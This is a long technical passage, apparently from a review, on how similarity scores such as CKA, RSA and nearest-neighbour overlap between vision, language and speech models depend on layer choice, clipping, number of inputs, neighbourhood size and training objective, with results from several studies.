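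Shi and colleagues trained image classifiers ending in two linear steps, which leave the same freedom to stretch the representation between them without changing the outputs. Without weight decay on those steps, that representation differed more from run to run than the outputs did, but the extra difference was only about a tenth of the total. Exchanging one run's stretching for another's changed 2 to 6 percent of an input's ten nearest neighbours. Most of the disagreement came from the networks having learned different functions. Weight decay, which developers commonly use, removed the extra difference in relative distances, so stretching probably explains little of a very low score.

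### Irrelevant features

Suppose model B contains an exact copy of model A's representation plus some extra features that are uncorrelated with it. Let r be the total variance of the extra features divided by that of the copy, and let D_copy and D_extra be their effective dimensions. Then

CKA = 1 / √(1 + r² · D_copy/D_extra)

which is always below (1/r) · √(D_extra/D_copy). As r grows, CKA falls towards zero, although nothing from model A is missing. If the copy has an effective dimension of 10 and a single extra feature has as much variance as the whole copy, CKA is 0.30. If the feature has three times as much, CKA is 0.10. Extra variance spread over many directions does less damage, with a CKA of 0.71 for equal variance over ten directions.

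In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) had to deal with this problem because they wanted networks that solve a task in an unusual way. They trained one network normally, then a second with a penalty for resembling the first. If the penalty had used CKA or RSA, the second network could have kept the old solution in some directions and filled the others with irrelevant activity, which can drive either score arbitrarily close to zero.

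They instead penalised how well linear regression predicts the first network's activity from the second's, a score that extra features in the second network can't lower. In the example with model B, regression from B to A stays perfect, while regression from A to B explains only 1/(1 + r) of the variance. The penalty produced networks that actually worked differently. On a task that requires adding up one of two noisy signals, ordinary networks kept the running total by settling into steady states, whereas the penalised ones had oscillating activity and didn't rely on steady states.

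The neighbour score falls too, because irrelevant features contribute to every distance. This could matter for language models, which have to track grammar and punctuation that have no counterpart in a picture. A researcher can ignore such features when claiming that one model contains what another has learned, but not when claiming that the two representations are the same.

### Too few recorded units

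Leaving features out also lowers the score. The formula from Chun and colleagues gives the size of this effect on debiased CKA, and Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) explain how it alters each direction of variation in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*. When researchers record only some of the neurons, the directions of greatest variation in the sample differ from those in the whole population. The strongest directions are preserved fairly well, but weaker ones mix with each other until they carry almost no information about the original directions.

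In the simplest case, one direction has more variance than the others, which all have equal variance. With n inputs and Q recorded neurons, that direction is detectable only if its variance is more than 1 + √(n/Q) times the variance of each other direction. For 1,000 inputs, this threshold is 2 with 1,000 neurons and 4.2 with 100. Below the threshold, the top direction in the sample is essentially unrelated to the true one.

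Kang and colleagues confirmed their theory on ResNet18. They compared a layer with random samples of its own activity, which should ideally give a CKA of 1, and the score dropped as the samples got smaller. Their correction works in three steps:

1. Assume that the variances of the population's directions fall off as a power law, and estimate how steeply from the sample.
2. Calculate how much each direction in the sample should overlap with each true direction.
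3. Find the similarity between the true directions that best explains the observed similarity.

The correction can recover only the leading directions, because the sample contains too little information about the others. It also depends on the power law being roughly right.

### Layers, tokens and clipping

Choosing the wrong layer can hide most of the agreement. Shi and colleagues compared DINOv2 with MPNet, a model trained to represent whole sentences, on photographs from the COCO dataset and their captions. Using 10,000 pictures and k = 100, they got a neighbour score of 0.077 from a middle layer of DINOv2 and 0.429 from the last layer. Another group had reported about 0.38 for the same two models, about five times the middle-layer score, so the choice of layer explained most of that difference.

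Across 15 pairs of vision models and sentence encoders, switching to the last vision layer raised the score by a median factor of 4.3. For language models, the same switch raised the median score from 0.043 to 0.144, with 1,024 pictures and k = 10. Changing the language model's layer changed the score by a factor of at most 1.4. These comparisons were exploratory and covered only five vision models of similar size.

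Taking the highest score across all pairs of layers avoids this error but raises the chance level. A reasonable compromise is to choose the pair using one set of inputs, then calculate its score and chance level on another.

The score also depends on how the text is reduced to one vector. Using a caption's last token probably worked badly for Huh and colleagues because a next-token model uses that position mainly to predict what comes next. Two captions about different things may have similar last vectors just because both end in a full stop. Averaging over all tokens recovers information about the content. In the COCO comparison with sentence encoders at the middle vision layer, averaging the vectors of five captions for each picture raised the median score by a further 17 percent, and subtracting the mean vector from each side raised it by 9 percent.

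Clipping extreme activations can reverse a conclusion. Shi and colleagues measured scores for the five sizes of BLOOMZ at the middle layer after subtracting chance. With clipping, both scores tended to rise with model size (the trend was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbours). Without clipping, both tended to fall (−1.00 and −0.92), and CKA fell at every step in size for all 17 vision models. The clipped CKA trend is not statistically clear (p = 0.12), but the reversal is large.

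The level of the scores changed as well. With clipping, CKA averaged between 0.11 and 0.13 above chance for the different sizes, and without it between 0.007 and 0.014. The neighbour score roughly halved. Raw CKA trends at the layer maximum also depended on clipping:

| Family | With clipping | Without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.50 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | −0.26 |
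| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.68 |

The most plausible explanation is the outlier features that Timkey and van Schijndel described. If a few features with huge values dominate the distances between a language model's representations, the other features barely affect the similarity score. Clipping the huge values gives the other features more influence, which is a good reason to clip, especially where the outliers barely affect the model's predictions. But the evidence for convergence then applies to the clipped representations, so a paper that reports a rising trend should also show the trend without clipping.

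### Does distortion explain the low scores of real models?

Shi and colleagues tested the explanation given at the start of this section, that models may agree on the order of distances and differ only in how they stretch them. They used 136 pairs of vision and language models and the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions. For each pair, they fitted increasingly flexible functions from one model's squared distances to the other's and measured how much of the difference each function removed.

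| Fit | Share removed, middle layer | Share removed, last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all distances by one number | 0.681 | 0.683 |
| Also add a constant (affine fit) | 0.190 | 0.148 |
| Use any increasing function | 0.0004 | 0.0012 |
| Use a separate increasing function for each input | 0.029 | 0.034 |
| Not removed | 0.102 | 0.123 |

The values are medians, and each row shows only what its fit adds to the previous one. The share in the first row is large mostly because the models use different units.

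A monotone distortion removes less than 1 percent of the difference that remains after an affine fit, and it removes less than a tenth of the total difference in each of the 136 pairs. Even a separate function for each input, the most general change that preserves every ranking of neighbours, leaves roughly three quarters of the difference that remains after the affine fit. The researchers fitted and tested the functions on the same data, so these figures, if anything, overstate how much distortion can explain.

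Adding the same amount to every distance also preserves their order and can lower ordinary CKA. But fitting such a constant removes much of the difference whenever two sets of distances are only weakly related, because the best guess for any distance is then close to the average, so a good fit isn't evidence of hidden agreement by itself. Debiased CKA settles whether an added constant is hiding agreement, because its centring step removes any constant added to the squared distances between inputs.

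So stretching is not the main difference between these models. The neighbour score had already suggested this, because a monotone distortion alone would leave the score at 1, and between language and vision models it is far lower.

### When to discount a low score

A researcher should discount a low score only after a check has found the agreement that the score missed. The possible causes leave different signs:

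| Possible cause | Check | Sign of hidden agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone distortion | Spearman RSA and the neighbour score | Both are high |
| Unequal stretching of directions | Linear regression both ways | Both predictions are accurate |
| Irrelevant features in one model | Linear regression both ways | Only the prediction from that model is accurate |
| Too few recorded units | Repeat with random subsets of the units | The score is still rising at the full number |
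| Layer, pooling or clipping | Repeat with other reasonable choices | The score rises well above its new chance level |

The regressions have to be tested on inputs not used to fit them, because a regression with at least as many features as inputs can usually fit any target. Even a good fit on new inputs shows only that the representations share information, not that they have the same geometry.

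If the neighbour score, Spearman RSA and both regressions are all low when every feature is included and the layers are well chosen, the models really do differ on those inputs. Trying other scores until one comes out high would not change that.

Most of these explanations don't apply to the score of 0.16. It counts neighbours, so a monotone distortion can't have lowered it, and the procedure of Huh and colleagues already guards against the problems with units, layers, tokens and clipping. Unequal stretching, irrelevant features and the details that captions leave out could still have lowered it. The score also depends on comparing only ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

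## Choosing how finely to compare: neighbourhood size, number of inputs and distances

Asking two models to agree on an input's ten nearest neighbours is a stricter test when there are more inputs to choose from. The ten nearest are about the closest 1 percent of 1,024 inputs, but the closest one in 1.5 million of 15 million inputs. The neighbourhood fraction, k/n, sets how fine the comparison is. For a photograph of a sports car, the closest 1 percent of a varied collection might be vehicles of all sorts, while the closest one in 1.5 million might be the same car from the same angle. Two models could both place the photograph near other vehicles but disagree about which of those vehicles are most similar to it.

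Take again two models that sort their inputs into the same 16 equal categories and agree on nothing else:

| Inputs (n) | Neighbours (k) | Neighbourhood fraction | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | about 1 in 100 | 0.16 |
| 1 million | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00016 |
| 15 million | 10 | 1 in 1.5 million | 0.00001 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.16 |

The models are equally alike in every row. With k fixed at 10, the score is inversely proportional to n, because each model's ten neighbours are a random sample from a category that grows with n. If k grows in proportion to n, the score stays the same.

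### The image-text score with millions of inputs

Koepke and colleagues ran this test on real models, the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B. They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions as queries but searched for neighbours in larger pools. They first used pools of up to a million Wikipedia pairs, then 15 million pairs from LAION, a collection of captioned web images.

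| Neighbours | 1,024 pairs | 15 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| k = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

When k was always one hundredth of n, the score remained stable.

Larger pools contain closer neighbours. When the pool grew from 1,024 pairs to a million, the average cosine similarity between a picture and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 in DINOv2, and between a caption and its nearest neighbour from 0.50 to 0.76 in OpenLLaMA. In the small pool, the nearest neighbour was sometimes unrelated, so two models could agree on it only because nothing closer was available. In the large pool, the vision model's nearest neighbour might show a car in the same pose while the language model's describes the same make of car, which counts as a disagreement even though both are good matches.

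The drop would mean little if it happened to every pair of models, so Koepke and colleagues also compared models that take the same kind of data. At k = 1, two sizes of OpenLLaMA scored between 0.59 and 0.62 for all pools up to a million, and two sizes of DINOv2 scored between 0.35 and 0.45. These are easy comparisons because two sizes of one model share a training recipe. DINOv2 and CLIP, which don't share one, scored lower. But no same-modality pair lost more than about half of its score over the range of pool sizes in which the image-text score fell fiftyfold.

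They also ruled out several simpler explanations. The score still fell when they chose the best layers separately for each pool, used larger models or models from other families, or replaced the Wikipedia captions with detailed descriptions of about 500 words. The longer descriptions raised the scores but did not stop the fall. Comparisons of text with video and with audio, on pools of up to 100,000 items, showed the same pattern.

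Koepke and colleagues conclude that language and vision models share coarse structure, such as which broad category an input belongs to, but arrange the inputs within a category differently. The trend with model size also depended on the fraction of inputs counted as neighbours. With a million pairs, better language models matched DINOv2 more closely when k = n/100, but not when k = 10. This also affects the claim of Gröger and colleagues that models converge on local neighbourhoods, since the neighbourhoods they used were not very local, covering about 1 percent of the inputs.

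### Is the fall only a change of scale?

Shi and colleagues reply that enlarging the pool changes what the score measures. Two models' neighbour lists differ when an input is among the k nearest in one model but not in the other. Adding inputs while keeping k fixed means that the k nearest lie closer, so the score depends on smaller distances. A high score at one scale and a low score at another can both be correct, and the fall in the score is at least partly due to this change of scale.

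To measure how quickly agreement fades, they computed the score at k = 10 on nested sets of 16,384 captioned photographs from COCO, starting with 256. The median score of 15 vision-language pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the score against the logarithm of n, the number of inputs. A slope of 0 means that extra inputs make no difference, and a slope of −1 means that doubling n halves the score.

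| Pairs of models | Number of pairs | Median slope | Change in score when n doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models differing only in random seed | 4 | −0.01 | −1% |
| Two vision models | 10 | −0.21 | −14% |
| A vision model and a language model | 15 | −0.57 | −33% |
| Chance level | | −1.00 | −50% |

The fiftyfold fall in the Wikipedia experiment, as n grew roughly a thousandfold, also gives an average slope of −0.57, although that experiment used k = 1 and different inputs.

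The seed pairs are the most useful for settling the dispute because they went through the same change of scale as the other pairs and their scores barely fell. A finer comparison therefore lowers the score only if the models agree less about close inputs than about distant ones, which is what Koepke and colleagues claim about language and vision models. Shi and colleagues explain how a larger pool affects the test, but their explanation doesn't remove the disagreement that the larger pool exposes.

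Pairs of vision models also lost agreement as the comparison became finer, even though both models received the same photographs. The models included DINOv2, MAE, a classifier and two models trained to match images with captions, so differences in training objective may produce some of the fall. Their training data also differed, so we can't attribute the fall to the objective alone.

However, a slope of −0.57 is well short of the −1 that two models would have if they shared only a few broad categories, as in the example with 16 categories. Language and vision models must therefore share some finer structure. Part of the fall in their scores comes from the fall in the chance level, which makes up over two fifths of the median score at 256 inputs. After correcting the first and last medians for chance, the slope between them is about −0.46. "Coarse" is therefore a matter of degree, and agreement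 fades gradually as the neighbourhoods shrink.

It is harder to say how much fine agreement remains with millions of inputs. The score of 0.008 is far above chance, but when Koepke and colleagues looked at examples from their largest pools, most of the matches were near-duplicates their filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently. Two models can match such copies without sharing any subtle structure.

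Identical representations must have a slope of 0 and unrelated ones a slope close to −1, so pairs with higher scores tend to have flatter slopes, and the order of the three groups by slope is largely their order by score. The slopes also depend on the layer. The table uses the middle layer of every model, and using the last layer of the vision models instead flattened the vision-language slope to −0.42. Shi and colleagues had planned to test whether their theory of boundary crossings could predict the scores on new sets of inputs, but they did not run the test because none of their estimation methods passed a preliminary check, so the theory has not yet been shown to predict the slopes.

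### When scores from different studies are comparable

On the COCO photographs, 10 neighbours among 1,000 inputs gave about the same score as 100 among 10,000, as expected if the score depends on the fraction of inputs counted as neighbours. At equal fractions, the median scores for k = 100 neighbours were within 4 percent of those for k = 10. The scores for k = 1 differed from those for k = 10 by up to 19 percent, probably because a single nearest neighbour depends on finer detail than the fraction alone captures.

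Shi and colleagues then fixed a tolerance in advance and repeated the test with sentence encoders such as MPNet in place of the language models. All 15 new pairs stayed within it, even though their median score at k = 10 fell from 0.105 to 0.013 as n grew. Some of this stability is trivial, because with k = 100 and n = 256 the neighbourhood covers 39 percent of the inputs and the vision-language score is only 1.1 times chance, which leaves little agreement that could vary. But the result also held for the sentence encoders on the larger sets, where scores were at least twice chance.

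Two published scores can therefore be compared only if, at a minimum, they use the same ratio of neighbours to inputs (k/n), a k of at least 10 and similar inputs. If one score uses ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs and the other uses ten among 10,000, readers can't separate the effect of scale from a difference between the models.

### Requiring the distances to agree

Comparing the distances to shared neighbours also makes a comparison stricter. Two models may agree that a wolf is among the nearest neighbours of a dog but place it at very different distances. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 204 vision-language pairs and the 1,024 Wikipedia inputs, using calibrated layer maxima.

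They divided each model's distances by their 90th percentile to remove differences in units. A shared neighbour then counted for less than 1 if its two distances, a and b, differed:

weight = (smaller of a and b / larger of a and b)^(1/τ)

A smaller tolerance τ makes the test stricter. If the distances differ by 10 percent, the neighbour keeps most of its weight at τ = 1 and almost none at τ = 0.01.

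| Tolerance τ | Weight when distances differ by 10% | Share of neighbour score kept | Correlation with language-model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 1 | 100% | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 86% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39% | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 6% | 0.27 |

The fall in the share is less dramatic than it looks, because any score of this kind must approach zero as τ does, unless some distances agree exactly. If every shared neighbour had the same mismatch, a mismatch of 17 percent would produce the 86 percent figure, and a mismatch of 10 percent would produce the 39 percent figure. Distances to shared neighbours therefore seem to agree roughly but not precisely. Even rough agreement may not be impressive, because the distances to an input's nearest neighbours often lie in a narrow range.

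The last column is better evidence. It gives the average rank correlation between model size and score within families of language models. This correlation weakened considerably under the stricter tolerance, whereas it would have stayed the same if the tolerance had shrunk all the scores by the same factor. Larger language models share more neighbours with vision models, but the trend is much less clear for the distances to those neighbours.

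You et al. conclude that models converge on relations between inputs much more than on distances. Systematic distortion of the distances and scattered errors in them both lower the weight, so their test can't distinguish between the two. They also tested only pairs of a text model and an image or video model. Without the same figures for two language models, or for two training runs of one model, we can't say whether keeping 6 percent at τ = 0.01 is unusually low.

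### Spanning trees and the claim of global agreement

All of these neighbour scores concern inputs that are close together. To test whether models also agree on the overall arrangement, You and colleagues compared minimum spanning trees. A spanning tree is a set of links that connects all the inputs without forming a loop, and the minimum spanning tree is the one with the smallest total length. One way to build it is as follows:

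1. List all pairs of inputs from the closest to the furthest apart.
2. Go down the list and link each pair, unless a chain of earlier links already connects the two inputs.
3. Stop when all n inputs are connected, which takes n − 1 links.

The score is the share of links that the two models' trees have in common. For the four pictures of cats and cars, model A's tree links cat to cat and car to car, while model B's links black to black and white to white. Both trees then join their two pairs with a link between the white cat and the black car. One link out of three matches, so the score is 0.33, although the neighbour score at k = 1 is 0. The chance level is 2/n, or 0.5 for four inputs, so a score of 0.33 is not evidence of agreement. With 1,024 inputs, the chance level is only 0.002.

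The tree has to connect all the groups of inputs, whereas an input's nearest neighbours may all be in its own group. You and colleagues therefore treat tree overlap as a measure of global structure. The overlap was above chance for all 204 pairs and generally rose with model size, so they concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. They acknowledge that a single link in the tree may be short.

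Shi and colleagues point out that most of the tree consists of nearest-neighbour links. If no two distances are equal, the link from an input to its nearest neighbour is always in the tree. The procedure considers links from shortest to longest, so it reaches this one before any other link from that input, while the input is still unconnected. Nearest-neighbour links make up at least half of any such tree. In 136 vision-language pairs, they made up a median of about 88 percent of the links the two trees shared.

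The 88 percent also needs a baseline. Nearest-neighbour links made up about 85 percent of each language model's whole tree, so a random selection of links would have contained nearly the same share. The 88 percent shows that tree overlap mostly repeats the neighbour score at k = 1, but it doesn't show that the models disagree about the remaining links. It also helps explain why tree overlap and the neighbour score had a rank correlation of 0.97 across the pairs that You and colleagues studied.

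The remaining links, called bridges, join the clusters that nearest-neighbour links form, so any evidence of global agreement has to come from them. Shi and colleagues measured them on 2,047 inputs:

| | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of bridges in common (chance: 0.001) | 0.016 | 0.035 |
| Pairs of models above chance | 93% | 100% |
| Average number of shared bridges per pair | 5.3 | 10.7 |
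| Trend with the size of BLOOMZ models | −0.16 | 0.57 |

The models agree on more bridges than chance would produce, but it is unclear whether this agreement grows with model size. The trend of 0.57 is not statistically significant after correction for several tests (p = 0.23), and it is based on only about eleven shared bridges per pair. Many bridges are probably also short, since they only have to join one small cluster to the next. Tree overlap is therefore some evidence that the models agree beyond the nearest neighbour, but little evidence that they are converging in how they arrange distant inputs. RSA or debiased CKA would test that more directly, because both use all the distances.

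### Which inputs to compare

Even with k, n and the score fixed, the result depends on what the inputs are. Koepke and colleagues compared vision models on ImageNet photographs. Pairs of models had neighbour scores between 0.48 and 0.68 when the collection had one photograph per category, and between 0.73 and 0.82 when it had twenty. With twenty, each photograph had 19 others from its own category, and the models' lists of ten neighbours consisted mainly of these. Two models that recognised the categories but picked ten of the 19 at random would score 10/19, or 0.53, on average. With one photograph per category, the models had to make finer distinctions, and they differed more.

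Uneven pairing can lower the score. Suppose a collection has twelve pictures for every caption. In a vision model, the nearest neighbours of a picture will often be other pictures for the same caption. The language model has only one copy of that caption, so the caption's nearest neighbour has to be about something else. Koepke and colleagues tested this by adding generated pictures and, separately, generated captions. The score fell in both tests, even when they counted any item from the right source as a match or held k/n constant. They prevented the fall by fixing a radius around each query, comparing all the inputs within it, and treating the items from one source as a single item. The fall therefore came from the uneven collection and is not evidence against a shared representation.

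The most detailed measurements of this problem come from speech. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) used vowels because their correct arrangement is known independently of any model. Vowels have well-established positions in a plane defined by the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which ordinary signal processing can measure from a recording. For 27 representations and 15 languages, Khaous and Wisniewski averaged the vectors for each vowel category and used RSA to compare the distances between categories with those in the plane.

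They measured the advantage of trained speech and audio models over simple spectral features that involve no learning, and found it to be 0.0545. They recalculated this advantage for random sets of five vowel categories drawn from the 28 in their English data. The results for two such sets differed by 0.146 on average, over two and a half times the advantage itself. Random sets may be less sensible than those a researcher would choose, but the difference was still about twice the advantage when they limited the draws to sets as spread out as the vowels of real languages.

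The number of categories, by contrast, hardly mattered. Going from five to 28 changed the average advantage by only 0.005, about as much as its standard error. This is consistent with the results for larger pools of pictures. RSA uses the distances between all pairs, so adding more inputs of the same kind doesn't make the comparison finer, whereas a neighbour score with a fixed k uses only the closest inputs, which get closer as n grows.

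Broader categories also hid differences between models. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 English vowels into 12, every representation's average score rose, but the six weakest gained 0.12 and the six strongest only 0.03. The lead of a strong speech model over untrained networks with the same architecture shrank from 0.317 to 0.224. Leaving out inputs can matter just as much. In Polish, the simple spectral features scored 0.047 higher than the trained models, but discarding vowels shorter than a tenth of a second reduced the gap to 0.002.

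The ranking of the models was more robust than the size of the differences. Between two random sets of 14 categories, the rankings of all 27 representations had a correlation of 0.93. With sets of five it was 0.54, and among the trained and spectral representations alone it was 0.31. These figures can't be applied directly to scores between language and vision models, because the sets are much smaller than the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs and averaging recordings into categories adds a choice that comparing single pictures doesn't involve. They do show that neither more inputs nor a better similarity measure can make up for an unrepresentative selection.

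### Reporting a curve instead of one number

Since agreement depends on scale, a study should report the neighbour score as a curve over k/n. The simplest way is to keep one large set of inputs and vary k. With a minimum of ten neighbours, the number of inputs determines how fine the comparison can get:

| Inputs | Smallest neighbourhood fraction at k = 10 |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% |
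| 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 0.001% |

Ten neighbours are about 1 percent of the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, so any finer comparison has to use fewer than ten. The pairs are enough to study broad agreement, but showing that models share fine structure requires at least tens of thousands of inputs, with near-duplicates removed.

The chance level at each point on the curve depends on the neighbourhood size. It is about 0.1 when the neighbourhood covers a tenth of the inputs and 0.001 when it covers a thousandth. All curves reach 1 when the neighbourhood includes all the other inputs, because any two models then have the same neighbours. Correcting each point for chance prevents this rise from being mistaken for similarity between the models.

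The same graph should include curves for two training runs that differ only in random seed and, where possible, for two different models that take the same kind of data. If the curve for a vision-language pair is close to these at 10 percent but falls well below them under 1 percent, the models share broad groupings but little of the detail. If it stays close down to 0.01 percent, they share much more of the detail. For a size trend, the graph needs a separate curve for each model size, since larger models may gain agreement at one scale and not at another. The report should also list the inputs used, by category if they have categories, and the rule for excluding any.

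## Measured values between objectives on the same kind of data

Two models that both take photographs, or both take text, can receive exactly the same inputs, so a low score between them can't be due to information missing from a caption. To isolate the effect of the training objective, researchers would ideally train one architecture on one dataset with two different objectives, and repeat each training run with several random seeds. The score between two runs with the same objective is the ceiling, and the effect of the objective is how far the score between objectives falls below it. Few studies come close to this design, and the two largest have no seed ceiling.

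### Seventy-eight vision models

Before comparing vision models with language models, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with one another. They gave each model 1,000 scene photographs from Places-365 and computed the raw neighbour score with k = 10. They also tested the models on 19 classification tasks, grouped them by performance, and averaged the neighbour scores within each group.

The more tasks the models in a group could solve, the more they agreed with one another. Huh and colleagues also tried other similarity scores, most of which ranked the pairs of models similarly. They show the levels of agreement only in a chart, so there is no exact figure to compare with 0.16. The chance level is 10/999, or about 0.01.

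The result is often cited as evidence that the objective makes little difference, but most of the models had the same kind of objective:

| Models | Number | Objective | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 49 | The same contrastive objective | 49 different image sets |
| ResNet-50 | 11 | Contrastive | 11 different image sets |
| Vision transformers | 17 | Classification, MAE, DINO or CLIP | Various |
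| ResNet-50 | 1 | None (random weights) | None |

Of the 3,003 possible pairs, 1,176 consist of two ResNet-18 networks that differ only in their training images. Many of those images were synthetic, and networks trained on them probably solved fewer tasks, so the variety among weak models may reflect their training data. The strong groups probably contain most of the transformers, which did have different objectives, so agreement within those groups is more relevant. But the study can't show how much the objective matters without separate scores for pairs with the same objective and pairs with different ones.

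### Sixty-four models on 23 datasets

Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared models grouped by objective: 30 supervised models (trained to predict labels), 20 self-supervised models (trained on images without labels) and 14 image-text models such as CLIP. The 23 test datasets ranged from everyday photographs to satellite pictures and medical scans.

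Their main score was linear CKA on up to 10,000 images per dataset, at one fixed layer near the end of each model. They did not calibrate this score, but the chance level would be only 0.01 with 10,000 images and an effective dimension of 100. They repeated the analysis with Spearman RSA and with a version of CKA that gives most of the weight to pairs of similar images.

Image-text models were the most similar to one another, whatever their architecture or training data. Self-supervised models were less alike. The similarity of supervised models depended most on the test images, and was high on photographs of pets and low on ImageNet. As in the study of 78 models, these levels appear in charts, without an average for each objective.

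The title of the paper refers to a different quantity, consistency, which Ciernik and colleagues measured as follows:

1. Compute CKA for every pair of models on one dataset. With 64 models, there are 2,016 pairs.
2. Do the same on a second dataset.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists.

Pairs of models that were relatively similar on one dataset tended to be relatively similar on another, with an average correlation of 0.756 over all pairs of datasets. This consistency was highest among self-supervised models and lowest between image-text and supervised models. Architecture and model size had less influence.

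Consistency can be high even when similarity is low. If every CKA value halved from one dataset to the next, the correlation would still be 1. Consistency also depends on how widely the similarities within a group are spread. Suppose each dataset adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a pair's usual CKA. If the usual values have a standard deviation of 0.2, the expected correlation is 0.2²/(0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.8. If they have a standard deviation of 0.05, it is 0.2, even though each pair's CKA varies no more between datasets than before.

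This could explain part of the advantage of self-supervised models. Nine of the 20 belong to the DINO and DINOv2 families, while others learned by solving jigsaw puzzles, detecting rotations or filling in missing patches. Similarities will vary widely in a group that includes both closely related and very different models. Ciernik and colleagues also mention that the variety of self-supervised tasks may explain the result.

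The objective is hard to separate from the training data here too. Only image-text models were trained on the largest datasets, and none of these models were trained on ImageNet. Every model in the group trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, was supervised. As a check, the researchers chose six models that combined the three kinds of objective with two architectures, and compared each with the larger groups. Self-supervised models were again the most consistent. This check controls for architecture and size, but not for training data.

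In another check, they changed only the training data, using four convolutional architectures, each trained once to classify ImageNet photographs and once to classify scenes from Places-365. The similarities among the scene-trained models were more consistent across datasets than those among the ImageNet-trained models. Four models form only six pairs, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the training data can affect consistency even when the objective stays the same.

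The listed models also allow a much better experiment. Nine of the self-supervised models are ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet-1k, each with a different method. The 36 pairs among them share an architecture and a training set, so their average CKA would come close to isolating the effect of the objective. That average would still need to be compared with a seed ceiling.

The study also found that many pairs of models had low CKA on ImageNet even though both models classified the images well. On narrower datasets, such as flowers or pets, models that performed well did have similar representations. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that models can recognise objects in varied photographs in several ways, including from the background, so good models need not rely on the same cues.

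### Supervised and self-supervised networks

Direct comparisons between two objectives are smaller but better controlled. In *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021) trained six ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. Three learned to classify the pictures, and three learned with SimCLR, a contrastive method that gives similar vectors to altered copies of the same picture, such as cropped or recoloured ones. The researchers computed uncalibrated linear CKA between the layers.

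Each block in a ResNet adds a correction to the representation it receives. After the first few layers, the corrections differed considerably between the two objectives, but the accumulated representations remained similar through most of the network, then diverged rapidly in the last group of blocks.

Grigg and colleagues ran two tests to explain the divergence:

- They altered every test picture in two random ways and measured CKA between the two sets of representations. In the SimCLR networks, it rose with depth, especially near the end, as the objective requires. In the supervised networks, it fell over most of the depth and rose only slightly in the last group.
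- They measured CKA between each layer and a table that recorded only the category of each picture. It rose with depth under both objectives, but much faster in the last blocks of the supervised networks.

The SimCLR networks had therefore learned a good deal about the categories without seeing any labels, but the supervised networks had not learned to ignore the alterations.

These results make the choice of layer especially important. Ciernik and colleagues compared models at the last layer, where models trained with different objectives differ most. A maximum over all layers may come from the early or middle layers, where they differ least. Neither score describes the whole network, though both can be correct.

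The SimCLR networks also trained for longer, making 1,300 passes through the data compared with 300 for the supervised networks, which saw milder alterations to the pictures. The alterations are part of the contrastive objective, but the difference in training time is separate from it and could account for some of the divergence.

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) also compared SimCLR with supervised training on CIFAR-10. CKA showed a larger difference between networks trained with different objectives than between networks trained from different random starting points. The paper then used stitching, which joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a small trainable layer. If the combined network still classifies well, the second network can use the first one's representation. Stitching worked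 whichever network came first, and the paper concluded that the networks differ only superficially, in directions that don't matter for classification.

Successful stitching doesn't establish that the representations are the same. The trainable layer can stretch some directions and discard others, much like linear regression, and it has to preserve only what the remaining layers need to tell ten categories apart. If two networks separated the categories perfectly but arranged the pictures within each category in unrelated ways, stitching could succeed completely even though their nearest neighbours within a category would match only by chance. The experiment shows that both objectives provide the information needed for this task, which is weaker agreement than the Platonic hypothesis describes.

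In Shi and colleagues' CIFAR-5m experiment, described earlier, InfoNCE and spectral networks shared less than half as many neighbours as two networks trained with the same objective. Both objectives are contrastive, so one might expect them to agree more than SimCLR and supervised classification do. However, the comparison used the final vectors, on which the objective acts directly. Earlier layers might have agreed more, as they did in Grigg and colleagues' experiment.

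The available evidence for masked prediction is less direct, because *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) compares layers within the same network. In a network trained to fill in missing parts of images, the layers had almost the same representations, with very high CKA between them. In a supervised network with the same architecture, the representations differed between layers. Layers were more alike in a network trained on masked prediction and then classification than in one trained only on classification.

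Such a pattern shows that the objectives organise the layers differently, but it is weak evidence of how similar the two networks are. CKA is the cosine of an angle, so if two supervised layers have a CKA of c with each other, a single representation can have a CKA of up to √((1 + c)/2) with both. For c = 0.2, this is 0.77. The nearly identical layers of the masked network could therefore still be quite similar to both early and late layers of the supervised network.

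### Next-token and masked language models

The one well-matched comparison for language predates large language models. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained models with the same transformer architecture for next-token prediction, masked prediction and translation, using the same sentences and the same random starting weights. For translation, they examined only the part of the model that reads the source sentence.

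They compared the models layer by layer on the more than 100,000 tokens in 5,000 sentences. Their score was PWCCA, the version of canonical correlation analysis that Ding and colleagues later tested on BERT. At each layer, they also compared models that had the same objective but different starting weights. The differences between objectives were much larger than those between random starts. This result held for two language pairs and several amounts of training data. The distances appear only in a chart.

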